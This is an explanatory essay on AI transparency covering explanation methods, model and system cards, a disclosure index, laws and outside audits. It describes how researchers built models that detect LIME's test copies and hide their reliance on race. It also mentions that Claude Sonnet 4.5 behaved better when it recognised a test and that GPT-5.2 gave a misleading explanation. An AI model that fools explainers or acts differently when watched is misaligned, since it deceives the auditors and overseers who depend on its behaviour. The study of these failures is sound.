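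### When true explanations disagree

Besides counterfactuals, another way to explain a decision after the event is to score how important each fact was. Many tools do this, and different tools can give different scores for the same decision.

A claimant who reported late, moved and is self-employed scores 6. One way to measure the importance of each fact is by its share of her points. Another method, called Shapley values, comes from game theory. It adds her facts to an empty file one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and counts how often each fact is the one that triggers the investigation. A third way is to remove each fact on its own and see whether she would still be investigated.

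| Measure | Late report | Recent move | Self-employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the points | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| How often it triggers the investigation | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Does removing it alone prevent the investigation? | Yes | No | No |

The office could therefore tell her lawyer that the move accounted for a third of the result, a sixth of it, or none. All three are correct, because they answer different questions. The office could pick whichever suits its case, and she wouldn't know it had a choice.

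Real models often have no published points rule to compare the numbers with. Many tools fit a simple model that imitates the complicated model for cases similar to the claimant's. Wachter and colleagues found that even in simple settings, such imitations varied widely in how much importance they gave each fact. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare them to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large or very small scales. Unlike an engineer using Newton's laws, a claimant who receives a simplified model doesn't know even roughly where it stops being accurate.

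A single number for a fact's importance can also hide how facts work together. In an example that Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow from the computer scientist Tim Miller, a man believes an animal with six legs and four wings is a bee. If he learns it has three wings, he will assume it lost one. If it has two, he may decide it is a fly. He will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings, so no fixed weight for wings can describe his reasoning.

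For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had also seen explanation methods contradict one another in their own work. They had no principled way to decide which to believe.

### When a true explanation hides the real basis

Disagreement may be accidental, but an organisation can also exploit the choice. Suppose the benefits office adds 2 points for foreign nationality, a factor that the Dutch tax administration's risk model used. A foreign claimant who reported late and has no other points against her scores 5. She would have scored 2 if she had reported on time, and 3 if she had been a citizen. The office writes to her about the late report. Its letter is true and gives her useful advice, but it conceals that the office doesn't investigate citizens who do the same thing.

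She could expose this by asking whether the office would have investigated her if she were a citizen. But she would have to suspect discrimination first, and the office would have to answer. Her case is a good argument for letting people choose some of the counterfactuals themselves. Even then, Wachter and colleagues doubt that explaining individual decisions is a good way to find bias, and recommend statistical analysis of many decisions.

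A developer can go further and build a model that causes the tool meant to explain it to give false reasons. LIME, one of the tools that Hase and Bansal tested on students, makes many altered copies of a person's record, runs them through the model and works out from the results which facts mattered. Many of the copies combine facts in ways that no real person's record would. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that detected such copies and used a harmless fact to decide them, while deciding realistic records by race or another protected characteristic. LIME then usually reported that the harmless fact had decided the case.

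This experiment shows that such deception is possible, not that any lender or public body has tried it. But explanations can also mislead unintentionally, as when GPT-5.2 cited a principle of inaction for a choice that it reversed once the genders changed. How far an explanation can be trusted therefore depends on how well somebody can check it. Counterfactuals have an advantage here because an inspector, though not the claimant herself, can rerun the file with the altered facts, or find a real claimant who has those facts and see what the office decided.

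### Rules that make no sense to people

An explanation can be true, complete and easy to read, and still not satisfy the person who gets it. Suppose the office finds that fraud is more common among people who submit their forms after midnight, and adds 4 points for submitting then. The office tells a claimant exactly what counted against her and how to avoid it, but she can't see what the time of day has to do with her honesty.

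In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules people cannot follow, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules people can follow but cannot make sense of. They argue that lawyers and computer scientists have concentrated on making models less inscrutable, and have assumed that once people can read a rule, they can tell whether it is good. The claimant's case shows why that assumption may fail. Forms submitted at night might come from organised fraudsters, or from nurses and cleaners who get home late. If they come from the nurses and cleaners, the office is penalising people for their jobs, but nobody can tell that by reading the rule.

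Intuition can also make people too trusting. Most people would accept that late reporters deserve suspicion, so they are unlikely to ask for evidence, even though late reports might come mainly from people whose employers are slow to send payslips. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to explain and record the choices behind a model, including what they were trying to predict and why they used the data they did, which would provide the justification that counterfactual explanations lack.

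Walmsley cites the philosopher Scott Robbins' argument that people often use machine learning because they don't already know which considerations are relevant, so insisting on familiar reasons would throw away its main benefit. This is persuasive for medicine, where an odd pattern in a scan may save a patient's life and where the English juries preferred accuracy. It is weaker for public benefits. The midnight rule might be statistically sound, but an office that investigates people because of it owes them a better reason than that the rule works on average.

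### Contesting a decision nobody can explain

Walmsley tentatively proposes that when nobody can say how a system reached its result, organisations give people the power to contest the result instead of an explanation. People can challenge a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it.

Walmsley describes several ways to do this. An organisation could have a person review the machine's output and take responsibility for the decision, though reviewers are slow and have their own biases. Developers could ask users during testing whether the results seem accurate and fair. They could also use successful challenges to retrain the model, much as a music service learns from the songs a listener dislikes. Walmsley admits that this comparison is limited, because a listener and a music service both benefit from better recommendations, whereas nearly every defendant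 has a reason to call her risk score too high. He suggests also learning from other signals, such as how often parole boards overrule the machine, or whether people repaid loans when the machine predicted they wouldn't. These signals are incomplete too, because a lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

The main objection to opacity here is that people need reasons to contest a decision. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, quotes the law professor Margot Kaminski: "If one has a right to correction, one needs to see errors." It also cites a Court of Justice ruling that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile.

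The strength of this objection depends on what the decision-maker claims about a person. A man who receives a demand for $13,000 can refute it with payslips, even if he has never heard of income averaging. A fraud-risk score is harder to refute because it isn't a claim that the person did anything. A claimant can prove that she is honest, and the office can agree and still maintain that it was right to check. To contest her selection, she has to know what the office recorded about her and which facts led the office to select her.

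She doesn't need to know more than that, however, which weakens the case for treating contestability as a substitute. Walmsley has in mind systems whose inner workings nobody understands, but a counterfactual explanation doesn't require that understanding. An organisation that decides from a table of facts can nearly always give people both reasons and an appeal. Walmsley's proposal is more useful where counterfactuals fail. The municipal recruitment tool, for example, scored candidates' written answers in a single unexplained step. A rejected candidate would learn little from hearing that some other wording would have scored higher, and would be better off if a person reread her answers.

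### Which complaints reasons answer

Giving people reasons answers directly the complaint that reasons are missing, at least if the office gives all the counterfactuals that matter and not only the one convenient for it. It answers the demand for a justification much less well, because a claimant can know exactly what counted against her and still not know why it should count.

Giving reasons to the person affected partly answers the complaint that errors can't be checked. A claimant can spot a wrong date in her own file more easily than an auditor can. But she can't tell from her letter whether the office wrongly suspects self-employed people more often than others. Even a hundred claimants comparing letters couldn't tell if the office had worded them carefully.

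An explanation answers the complaint about undisclosed use only if organisations give it without being asked. The European rights to an explanation mostly require the person to ask for one, and someone who doesn't know she has a fraud score won't ask about it. This is one reason BEUC wants organisations to explain significant decisions unprompted.

Explanations leave most secrecy in place. Wachter and colleagues regard this as an advantage because companies are more likely to accept a duty that lets them keep their formulas secret. Explanations don't help with unforeseen behaviour, because they come after the decision. They also don't make anyone accountable for harm, though a claimant who knows why the office investigated her has something specific to raise in court.

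## Transparency as published documentation

On this definition, a system is transparent to the extent that its developer or operator has published a specified list of facts about it, such as what data it was trained on, how testers checked it and who may use it. This documentation is for anyone who wants to read it, unlike a letter explaining a decision, which is written for one person.

This is the easiest kind of transparency to measure, because a checker can compare what has been published against the list. But the result depends on who writes the list. If the only item on it is whether the benefits office has announced that it scores claimants, one sentence on the office's website is enough for full marks. The same office fails most of a list that also includes the points, the cut-off and the results of past investigations.

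### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Manufacturers of electronic components supply each part with a datasheet describing how it performs and under what conditions. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed doing the same for training data. A dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is unsuitable for and who maintains it.

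Margaret Mitchell and colleagues extended the idea to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a page or two long. It describes the model's intended uses, its training and test data, and any ethical concerns, and it reports test results separately for different groups of people, such as older women or younger men. The separate results are probably the most useful part, because an average can hide a high error rate in a small group. A face-recognition model that is right 95% of the time overall could still be wrong 30% of the time for a tenth of the people it is used on.

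Developers of large language models now publish system cards, which describe a model and the filters and rules around it. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and the cards have since become very long. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a catalogue of 28 such documents from nine developers, lists the one for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 28,000 words.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) breaks down the 122-page card that Anthropic published for its two Claude 4 models:

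- about 10 pages on safety tests, such as how the models respond to harmful requests;
- 29 pages on alignment, including whether the models deceive people or pursue goals of their own;
- 36 pages on the most serious risks, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon;
- 2 pages on tests by outside organisations.

The Claude 4 system card also includes sections on whether the models cheat at tasks and whether they might have welfare. In 2019, a model card was meant to help a buyer decide whether a model suited her purpose, whereas a system card mostly sets out the developer's case that the model is safe enough to release. Training data gets much less space. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the Claude 4 card lists the kinds of source Anthropic used, including public web pages, third-party data, paid contractors' work and conversations from users who had agreed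 to their use. That passage doesn't name any publisher or dataset.

### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose about their main foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about the consequences.

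Two of the indicators show how specific the conditions are:

| Indicator | What earns the point | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities taxonomy | A list of the abilities that the company deliberately trained for in the later stages of training | A general description of what the model can do |
| External reproducibility of capabilities evaluation | The code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the company's tests | The test results alone |

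*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) is the third edition of the index and scores 13 companies. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Every company then had a chance to respond, which raised scores by nearly 10 points on average.

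A company can earn some points by admitting that it doesn't know something. If it trained its model on rented computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it passes the energy indicator by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. This seems fair to the company, but readers still don't learn how much energy was used.

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Are the main model's weights public? |
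|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | No |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | No |
| Google | 47 | 41 | No |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | No |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | No |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Yes |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Yes |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | No |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | No |
| xAI | – | 14 | No |

The mean score was just over 40, down from 58 in May 2024. All 13 companies publish their terms of use and a log of changes to the model, and 12 publish test results on what their model can do. Only four published the results of pre-release risk tests with the model, and only three published evidence on how well their safeguards work. Companies disclosed least about the size and make-up of their training data, where they earned an average of 15% of the available points.

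IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, including training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. It is weaker evidence that developers of the largest models can do the same. IBM put the cost of building its model at about $10 million, and Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to use the most computing power were also the most secretive about how much they used. Google argued that exact figures on computing power would help competitors and attackers work out its methods.

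Companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, more than twice the average for the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for this information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. If that is right, companies disclose most to people who can switch suppliers, which a benefits claimant can't do because she didn't choose the office's supplier.

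### How much of the fall is real

Most of the drop from 58 to 40, about 11 points, comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average fell from about 55 to 49. Five companies with an average of about 63 left the index, and four with an average of 21.5 joined.

The remaining 6 points are hard to interpret because the test also became harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered and only 9 stayed the same. For example, a company used to get a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", but in 2025 it could lose that point without removing anything it had published.

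In 2025 the researchers also compiled the reports on Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own the year before. A company that writes its own report can publish new facts in it, which outsiders searching public documents can't do. Companies that wrote their own reports scored an average of 54 in 2025, and the others averaged 25, though companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive in general.

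The better evidence of decline is what individual companies stopped disclosing. AI21 Labs used to report that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but it no longer gives a figure. OpenAI no longer names Microsoft as the supplier of its computing power. Meta disclosed how many chips it used to train an earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. These cases don't depend on the scoring, and they make the fall in Meta's score from 60 to 31 more believable than the fall in the average.

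The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a narrower review from May 2026 that partly overlaps with the index. Two researchers at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry and civil society, read more than 150 documents to see what 13 developers disclose about the effects of their models once people are using them. Partnership on AI says the public information is scattered and incomplete, with a few leading organisations well ahead of the rest.

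### What laws and standards require

Until recently, developers decided for themselves what to publish. Several laws now require some disclosure, although much of it goes to regulators and not to the public.

| Rule | Whom it applies to | What they must publish | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU | A summary of the training data | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
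| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A report with each new model and, from big companies, a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Big developers of the largest models | A safety framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Anyone who adopts it | Nothing in particular | Published in 2025 |
| IEEE 7001 | Anyone who adopts it | Depends on the level they aim for | Published in 2022 |

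Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. The developer must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The public gets only a summary of the training data. The official template for that summary covers the main datasets and the website domains that supplied the most text, which is much more than the Claude 4 card disclosed. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

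A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply. It includes a standard form for the technical documentation and encourages companies to consider making some of it public. Wan and colleagues count seven of their 13 companies as full signatories, including Mistral, which scored 18. Signing is therefore weak evidence of how open a company is with the public. Wan and colleagues expect the training-data summaries to raise future scores, but no later edition has tested this yet.

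The Act has separate documentation rules for high-risk systems, which could include the benefits office's network. Under these rules, organisations that use such a system to make or assist decisions about people will have to tell those people they are using it. The EU has postponed the rules until December 2027.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before they release a new one, they must publish basic facts such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also publish a framework that explains how they manage such risks, and follow it. They can leave trade secrets and security details out of these documents, but must describe and justify any omissions as far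 as they can. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. Big developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

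These American laws address fears about the most powerful models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A system that wrongly accused thousands of claimants of fraud, one at a time, would not meet that definition.

ISO/IEC 12792 and IEEE 7001 are both voluntary standards. ISO/IEC 12792, the taxonomy behind the broadest of the official definitions, leaves a regulator or customer to choose which facts an organisation must disclose. IEEE 7001, from a professional association of engineers, sets separate levels, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal cases.

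For users, a manual is enough for level 1 and interactive training material for level 2. The higher levels require more than documents. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4 she can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanations that adapt to the user. A leaflet about the benefits score would put the office near the bottom of this scale, while a web page where a claimant could change her facts and see her new score would put it near level 4. A single total, like the one in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, can't show that a system serves investigators well and users badly.

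### Developers report on themselves

Most published documentation comes from the company that gains the most from a good impression. For example, companies publish test results partly as advertising, and readers usually can't tell how much the results mean.

One reason is that the test questions may have been in a model's training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues recount in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) that GPT-4 solved all 10 programming problems in a set from before 2021 and none in a more recent set. The older problems and their solutions were probably in its training data. A company could help readers judge its results by publishing how much its training data overlaps with the test. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies did this adequately, and that only AI21 Labs and IBM published what outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

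Companies also choose what to test. Stanford HAI reports that developers of the most advanced models rarely publish results on standard tests of qualities such as fairness. Timing matters too, because a document that appears after release can't inform anyone's decision to start using the model. British lawmakers complained that Google had broken a public commitment by publishing its model card for Gemini 2.5 late.

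Even published facts can be hard to find. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for information about the six companies that hadn't written reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. Specialists overlooked this much after weeks of searching, so an ordinary reader would probably miss more.

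Laws like SB 53 help with outright lies but do less about a selective account in which every sentence is true. Addressing that problem requires an outsider who can examine more than the company chose to publish.

### Unequal facts with equal weights

A checklist gives every fact equal weight. Suppose a list for benefits offices has ten items, of which nine cover matters such as the supplier's name, the complaints address and the date of the last update, and one is the points rule. An office that publishes everything except the points rule scores 90%, while an office that publishes only the points rule scores 10%, even though its claimants know far more about why they are under investigation.

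EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases open models, made this objection to the first edition of the index in 2023. It considers releasing a model's weights and training data the foundation of transparency in research, but by its count, doing so earned 3 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model. EleutherAI argued that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product, and that large companies could raise their scores by hiring people to write documents. It said a gun manufacturer likewise doesn't become more transparent by handing out leaflets about firearm injuries.

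EleutherAI had an interest in the dispute, since some of the critics had worked on a model they thought the index had scored unfairly. The comparison with guns also goes too far, because buyers would learn something from a leaflet with accurate injury rates for that manufacturer's own guns. But the criticism of the weighting is right and still applies to the 2025 edition, where publishing terms of use earns one point, as does each of these: public weights, access to the training data, a reproducible description of that data, and the code to train the model.

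The researchers addressed part of the criticism by making indicators stricter and requiring code for reproducibility. They also began giving companies an example of a good answer for every indicator. IBM, whose score rose by 31 points, followed the format of the examples almost every time. It may have done so to score well, but the facts it published are just as useful. EleutherAI therefore seems to have been partly right that companies would tailor their answers to the index, though this seems less harmful than it feared.

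No weighting of the indicators would suit everyone, since a copyright holder cares about training data and a safety researcher cares about risk tests. Looking up the indicators that matter for a particular purpose makes more sense than comparing totals.

### Open weights are not open data

People often call a model "open" when anyone can download its weights. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can then run the model on inputs of their choice, alter it or study its internals. Documents alone don't allow any of this. But the weights don't come with a list of the training texts, so a writer who downloads them can't look up whether the developer used her book, and a researcher can't look up whether a test question was in the training data.

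Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the detailed account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. A few developers go further, including a Swiss public consortium that, according to Mozilla, released its model's weights, data and training code.

In the 2025 index, the five companies with public weights averaged 50 and the other eight averaged 35. Most of that gap is due to IBM, without which the open group averages 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, all scored 32 or less, while Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights. Openness and disclosure are best treated as separate, though some companies combine them. The EU AI Act partly conflates them by exempting many developers of free and open-source models from writing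 technical documentation. These developers must still summarise their training data, and the exemption doesn't apply if the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

If the benefits office published its network's weights, a programmer could run the network to compute all eight scores in an afternoon. But she wouldn't learn which past cases the office had trained it on, or whether those cases came from investigators who already distrusted the self-employed.

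### Values that nobody chose

Nyrup (2022), in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, argues that even if a developer published every design decision honestly and in full, readers could still miss some of the values the system promotes. He calls a design decision value-laden if a reasonable designer could have decided differently and the difference affects things people care about.

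Disclosure works well for decisions about what a model should aim at. In one of Nyrup's examples, a company wants software that finds good job applicants. Teamwork is hard to measure, so the designers train the model to predict sales figures. If the company publishes that choice, an applicant can see that the model will favour good salespeople over good colleagues, and can object.

Published documentation works less well when a choice has effects that the designers didn't foresee. An American system for identifying patients who needed extra care used healthcare spending as a measure of need. Black patients tended to have less money to spend on care than other equally ill patients, so the system underestimated their needs. The designers could have disclosed that they used spending, and most readers would have found the choice reasonable.

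Designers don't choose everything a model does. Nyrup describes a skin lesion classifier that learned to associate rulers with cancer, because doctors had photographed malignant lesions next to a ruler more often than benign ones. Nobody decided that rulers should count, so a complete record of the designers' decisions would not mention them.

The same could happen at the benefits office if it trained a larger network on claimants' whole files. Suppose one branch had always investigated more people than the others and so found more fraud. The network might learn to flag any form with that branch's stamp as likely fraud. Claimants from that branch would have no warning of this, even if the office published its aims, data sources and reasons for every design decision.

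Nyrup's examples of this kind are plain malfunctions, and he infers that training could also produce a system that favours one reasonable interpretation of its goal over another without this being obvious. GPT-5.2's unequal treatment of men and women in the driverless-car dilemma is closer to that possibility, since OpenAI probably didn't choose it.

The natural remedy is to publish a system's effects as well as its design, as model cards do when they report results by group. Nyrup agrees that this is needed, but a developer can disclose only what it has noticed. The office would find the pattern if it thought to compare its branches. His argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on design documents alone, as Selbst and Barocas' proposal might lead regulators to do. It is a weaker objection to documentation that includes thorough and repeated testing.

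### A public notice for the benefits score

For a system as simple as the benefits office's, a useful notice would fit on one page. The UK already asks government departments to publish records of this kind under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The office's might contain the following, with invented results:

| Item | What the notice would say |
|---|---|
| Use | The office scores every claimant to decide whom to investigate for fraud. |
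| Facts used | Late income report, move in the past year, self-employment |
| Rule | 3 points, 2 points and 1 point. The office investigates anyone with 4 or more. |
| Origin of the rule | Who set the points, when, and what evidence they had |
| Results last year | 1,000 investigations of self-employed people found 50 cases of fraud. 1,000 investigations of other people found 150. |
| Known gaps | The office does not know how much fraud it misses among people it doesn't investigate. |
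| Changes | The date and content of every change to the rule or the network |
| Responsibility | The official in charge, the software supplier, and how to appeal |

An office would be most tempted to leave out the results. Here, investigations of self-employed claimants are only a third as likely to find fraud as investigations of other claimants. This gives claimants and journalists a good reason to ask why the rule adds a point for self-employment, though it doesn't prove the rule is wrong.

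If the office was worried about gaming, it could withhold the points and publish everything else. Since it makes its decisions with the network, it should also say how it checked that the network matches the rule, and check again whenever it retrains the network or changes its forms.

### Which complaints documentation answers

Published documentation answers the complaint about secrecy most directly, because it tells people what the owner knows. How completely it does so depends on which facts the owner must publish and what it may withhold. Loomis would have learned how COMPAS weighed his answers if the law had required Northpointe to publish its formula, but documentation that left out the formula would not have helped him.

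Published documentation answers the complaint about undisclosed use only if it reaches the people affected. The Dutch government announced each SyRI project in its official gazette, which few of the people investigated are likely to have read. The office's notice has the same weakness unless the office also writes to claimants. Documents about general-purpose models help even less, since they rarely identify the organisations that use the model to make decisions.

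Published documentation partly answers the complaint that people cannot check a system for errors. Results broken down by group can reveal a bias that no individual could see in her own case, but the public has to trust the organisation that produced those results.

Documentation describes a system in general, so it doesn't give a claimant the reasons for her own result unless the published rule is short enough for her to add up her own points.

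A system card can warn people about unexpected behaviour by reporting what testers found and what they couldn't rule out, but it can't describe behaviour the developer hasn't discovered. Making the card longer doesn't make the model's behaviour easier to predict.

A notice that names an official tells people whom to pursue for harm, though it doesn't make the official answer for it. A published commitment gives a court or regulator something to hold a company to. SB 53, for example, holds companies to the safety frameworks they publish.

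## Transparency as outside inspection, and its link to accountability

On this definition, a system is transparent to the extent that someone independent of its developer and operator can check specified claims about it and report the result. The public may see very little of the system itself, just as diners rarely see a restaurant's kitchen but a hygiene inspector does. An audit is one such check, and its value depends on what the auditor can inspect and what she can publish.

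### What an auditor can see

In the simplest audits, the auditor only submits inputs to a system and records the outputs. Researchers tested for discrimination this way long before AI. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of American car dealers in which women and minorities were offered worse prices than white men even when they used the same negotiating strategy. A description of how dealers bargain could not have revealed this disparity.

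Querying is the weakest kind of access to a trained model, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this access because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. At the benefits office, eight queries would show the network's output for every combination of its three yes-or-no facts. With 20 such facts, there would be 1,048,576 combinations, and an auditor who tried 10,000 at random would cover about 1% of them. Kroll and colleagues add that the tested cases reveal little about untested ones, even very similar ones, or about why a system treated two people differently.

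*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that auditors should also have access to a model's insides. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most, and use this to guide the search for failures. She can also switch off parts of the model, or train it a little further to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that its refusals normally hide. The developer doesn't have to hand over a copy of the weights, because the auditor can run these tests on the developer's computers.

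Casper and colleagues also recommend access to information beyond the model itself, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results. At the benefits office, each addition would let an auditor find something new.

| Access | What the auditor could find | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Self-employment raises a claimant's score | Faults on inputs she doesn't try |
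| Weights as well | A unit that has never affected a score but would if a claimant moved twice | Whether the people flagged had committed fraud |
| Records and staff as well | Investigations of self-employed people rarely find fraud, and officials knew this | Anything that nobody wrote down or will admit |

Records can matter more than the model. An auditor who queried the Robodebt system would soon have worked out that it averaged people's incomes, but would have had to read the department's files to learn that lawyers had warned against the averaging.

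*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says that the results of querying a system are guaranteed to match how it would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the same version that people use and that version behaves the same way when tested. Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, as Kroll and colleagues note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also behaved better when it recognised a test, though nobody seems to have intended this.

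### Proving that the office followed its rule

A claimant who has read the office's published rule can still wonder whether the office used it in her case or whether an official singled her out. She wants what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that the office fixed its rule before it knew whom the rule would affect and then applied it to everyone. They show how an office could prove this while keeping the rule secret.

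1. The office commits to its rule. In a common version of the method, it combines the text of the rule with a long random number, called an opening key, and a standard function turns the two into a short string of characters. The office publishes the string. Nobody can work out the rule from it, and the office can't later find a different rule that fits.
2. For each claimant, the office makes two more commitments, one to the facts it recorded about her and one to her result.
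3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed facts, gives the committed result. The proof reveals nothing else about any of them.
4. If the claimant challenges the decision, a court can order the office to reveal the rule, the facts and the keys, and check that they match what it published.

The random keys are essential because there are only eight possible combinations of facts. If no key were used, anyone could compute the string for each combination and see which matched the claimant's.

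A standard teaching example shows how step 3 is possible. A woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls are different colours without telling him which is red. He holds them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Proofs about a benefits score use arithmetic, but they also depend on random challenges that a cheat would almost certainly fail.

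Such a proof could have shown the Houston teachers whether the supplier had applied its formula correctly to them, without revealing the formula or other pupils' test results. It would also protect privacy better than a confidential examiner, since nobody outside would need to see the results. But Kroll and colleagues warn that these methods can be inefficient for some uses, and that designers should build them in from the start because adding them later is much harder.

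They also deal with decisions made partly by chance. Suppose the office investigates one in every hundred low-scoring claimants at random, to learn how much fraud its rule misses. A claimant who is picked can't tell whether it was by chance or because an official holds a grudge, and an official could rerun the draw until it produced the name he wanted. To prevent this, the office can commit to a secret random number in advance and combine it with a number that the claimant writes on her form. The combination decides whether she is picked, so neither can fix the result alone.

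Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows the rule is fair. The office could commit to a rule that adds 2 points for foreign nationality, apply it to every foreign claimant, and still pass. Robodebt's formula would have passed too, because it averaged everyone's income in the same way.

Proofs can cover some questions of fairness. The office could prove, still without revealing the rule, that a claimant's score would have been the same if she had been of a different nationality. But somebody has to choose which properties the office must prove, and a rule that ignores nationality can still penalise claimants from the postcodes where most immigrants live.

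The proof also doesn't show that the recorded facts are true. If the office lost a claimant's form, it could still prove that it had correctly given her 3 points for a late report, even though she had reported on time. She would notice the mistake only if the office gave her the key to the facts it had recorded about her.

A rule as short as the office's would probably not stay secret. Once claimants of all eight kinds compared results, they would know exactly which combinations lead to an investigation, so the office might as well publish its points. The method is more useful for long rules that have a good reason to stay secret, such as those for choosing which tax returns to examine.

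### METR's inspection of Anthropic

For the most advanced models, outside inspection currently depends more on trust than on proof. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions.

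METR's first big report under this arrangement examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

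Readers can't check most of the basis for METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, while METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed the redactions at information that could speed up other AI developers.

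Inspection reports can be published with less redaction than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that its text pointed out every redaction by the companies that was important to its conclusions. The later inspection looked at how Anthropic develops its models, and that information is probably more valuable to competitors.

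Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, takes the redactions as a sign that METR saw a stronger case than it could publish (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026)). That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let Congress see the full evidence without the company's permission.

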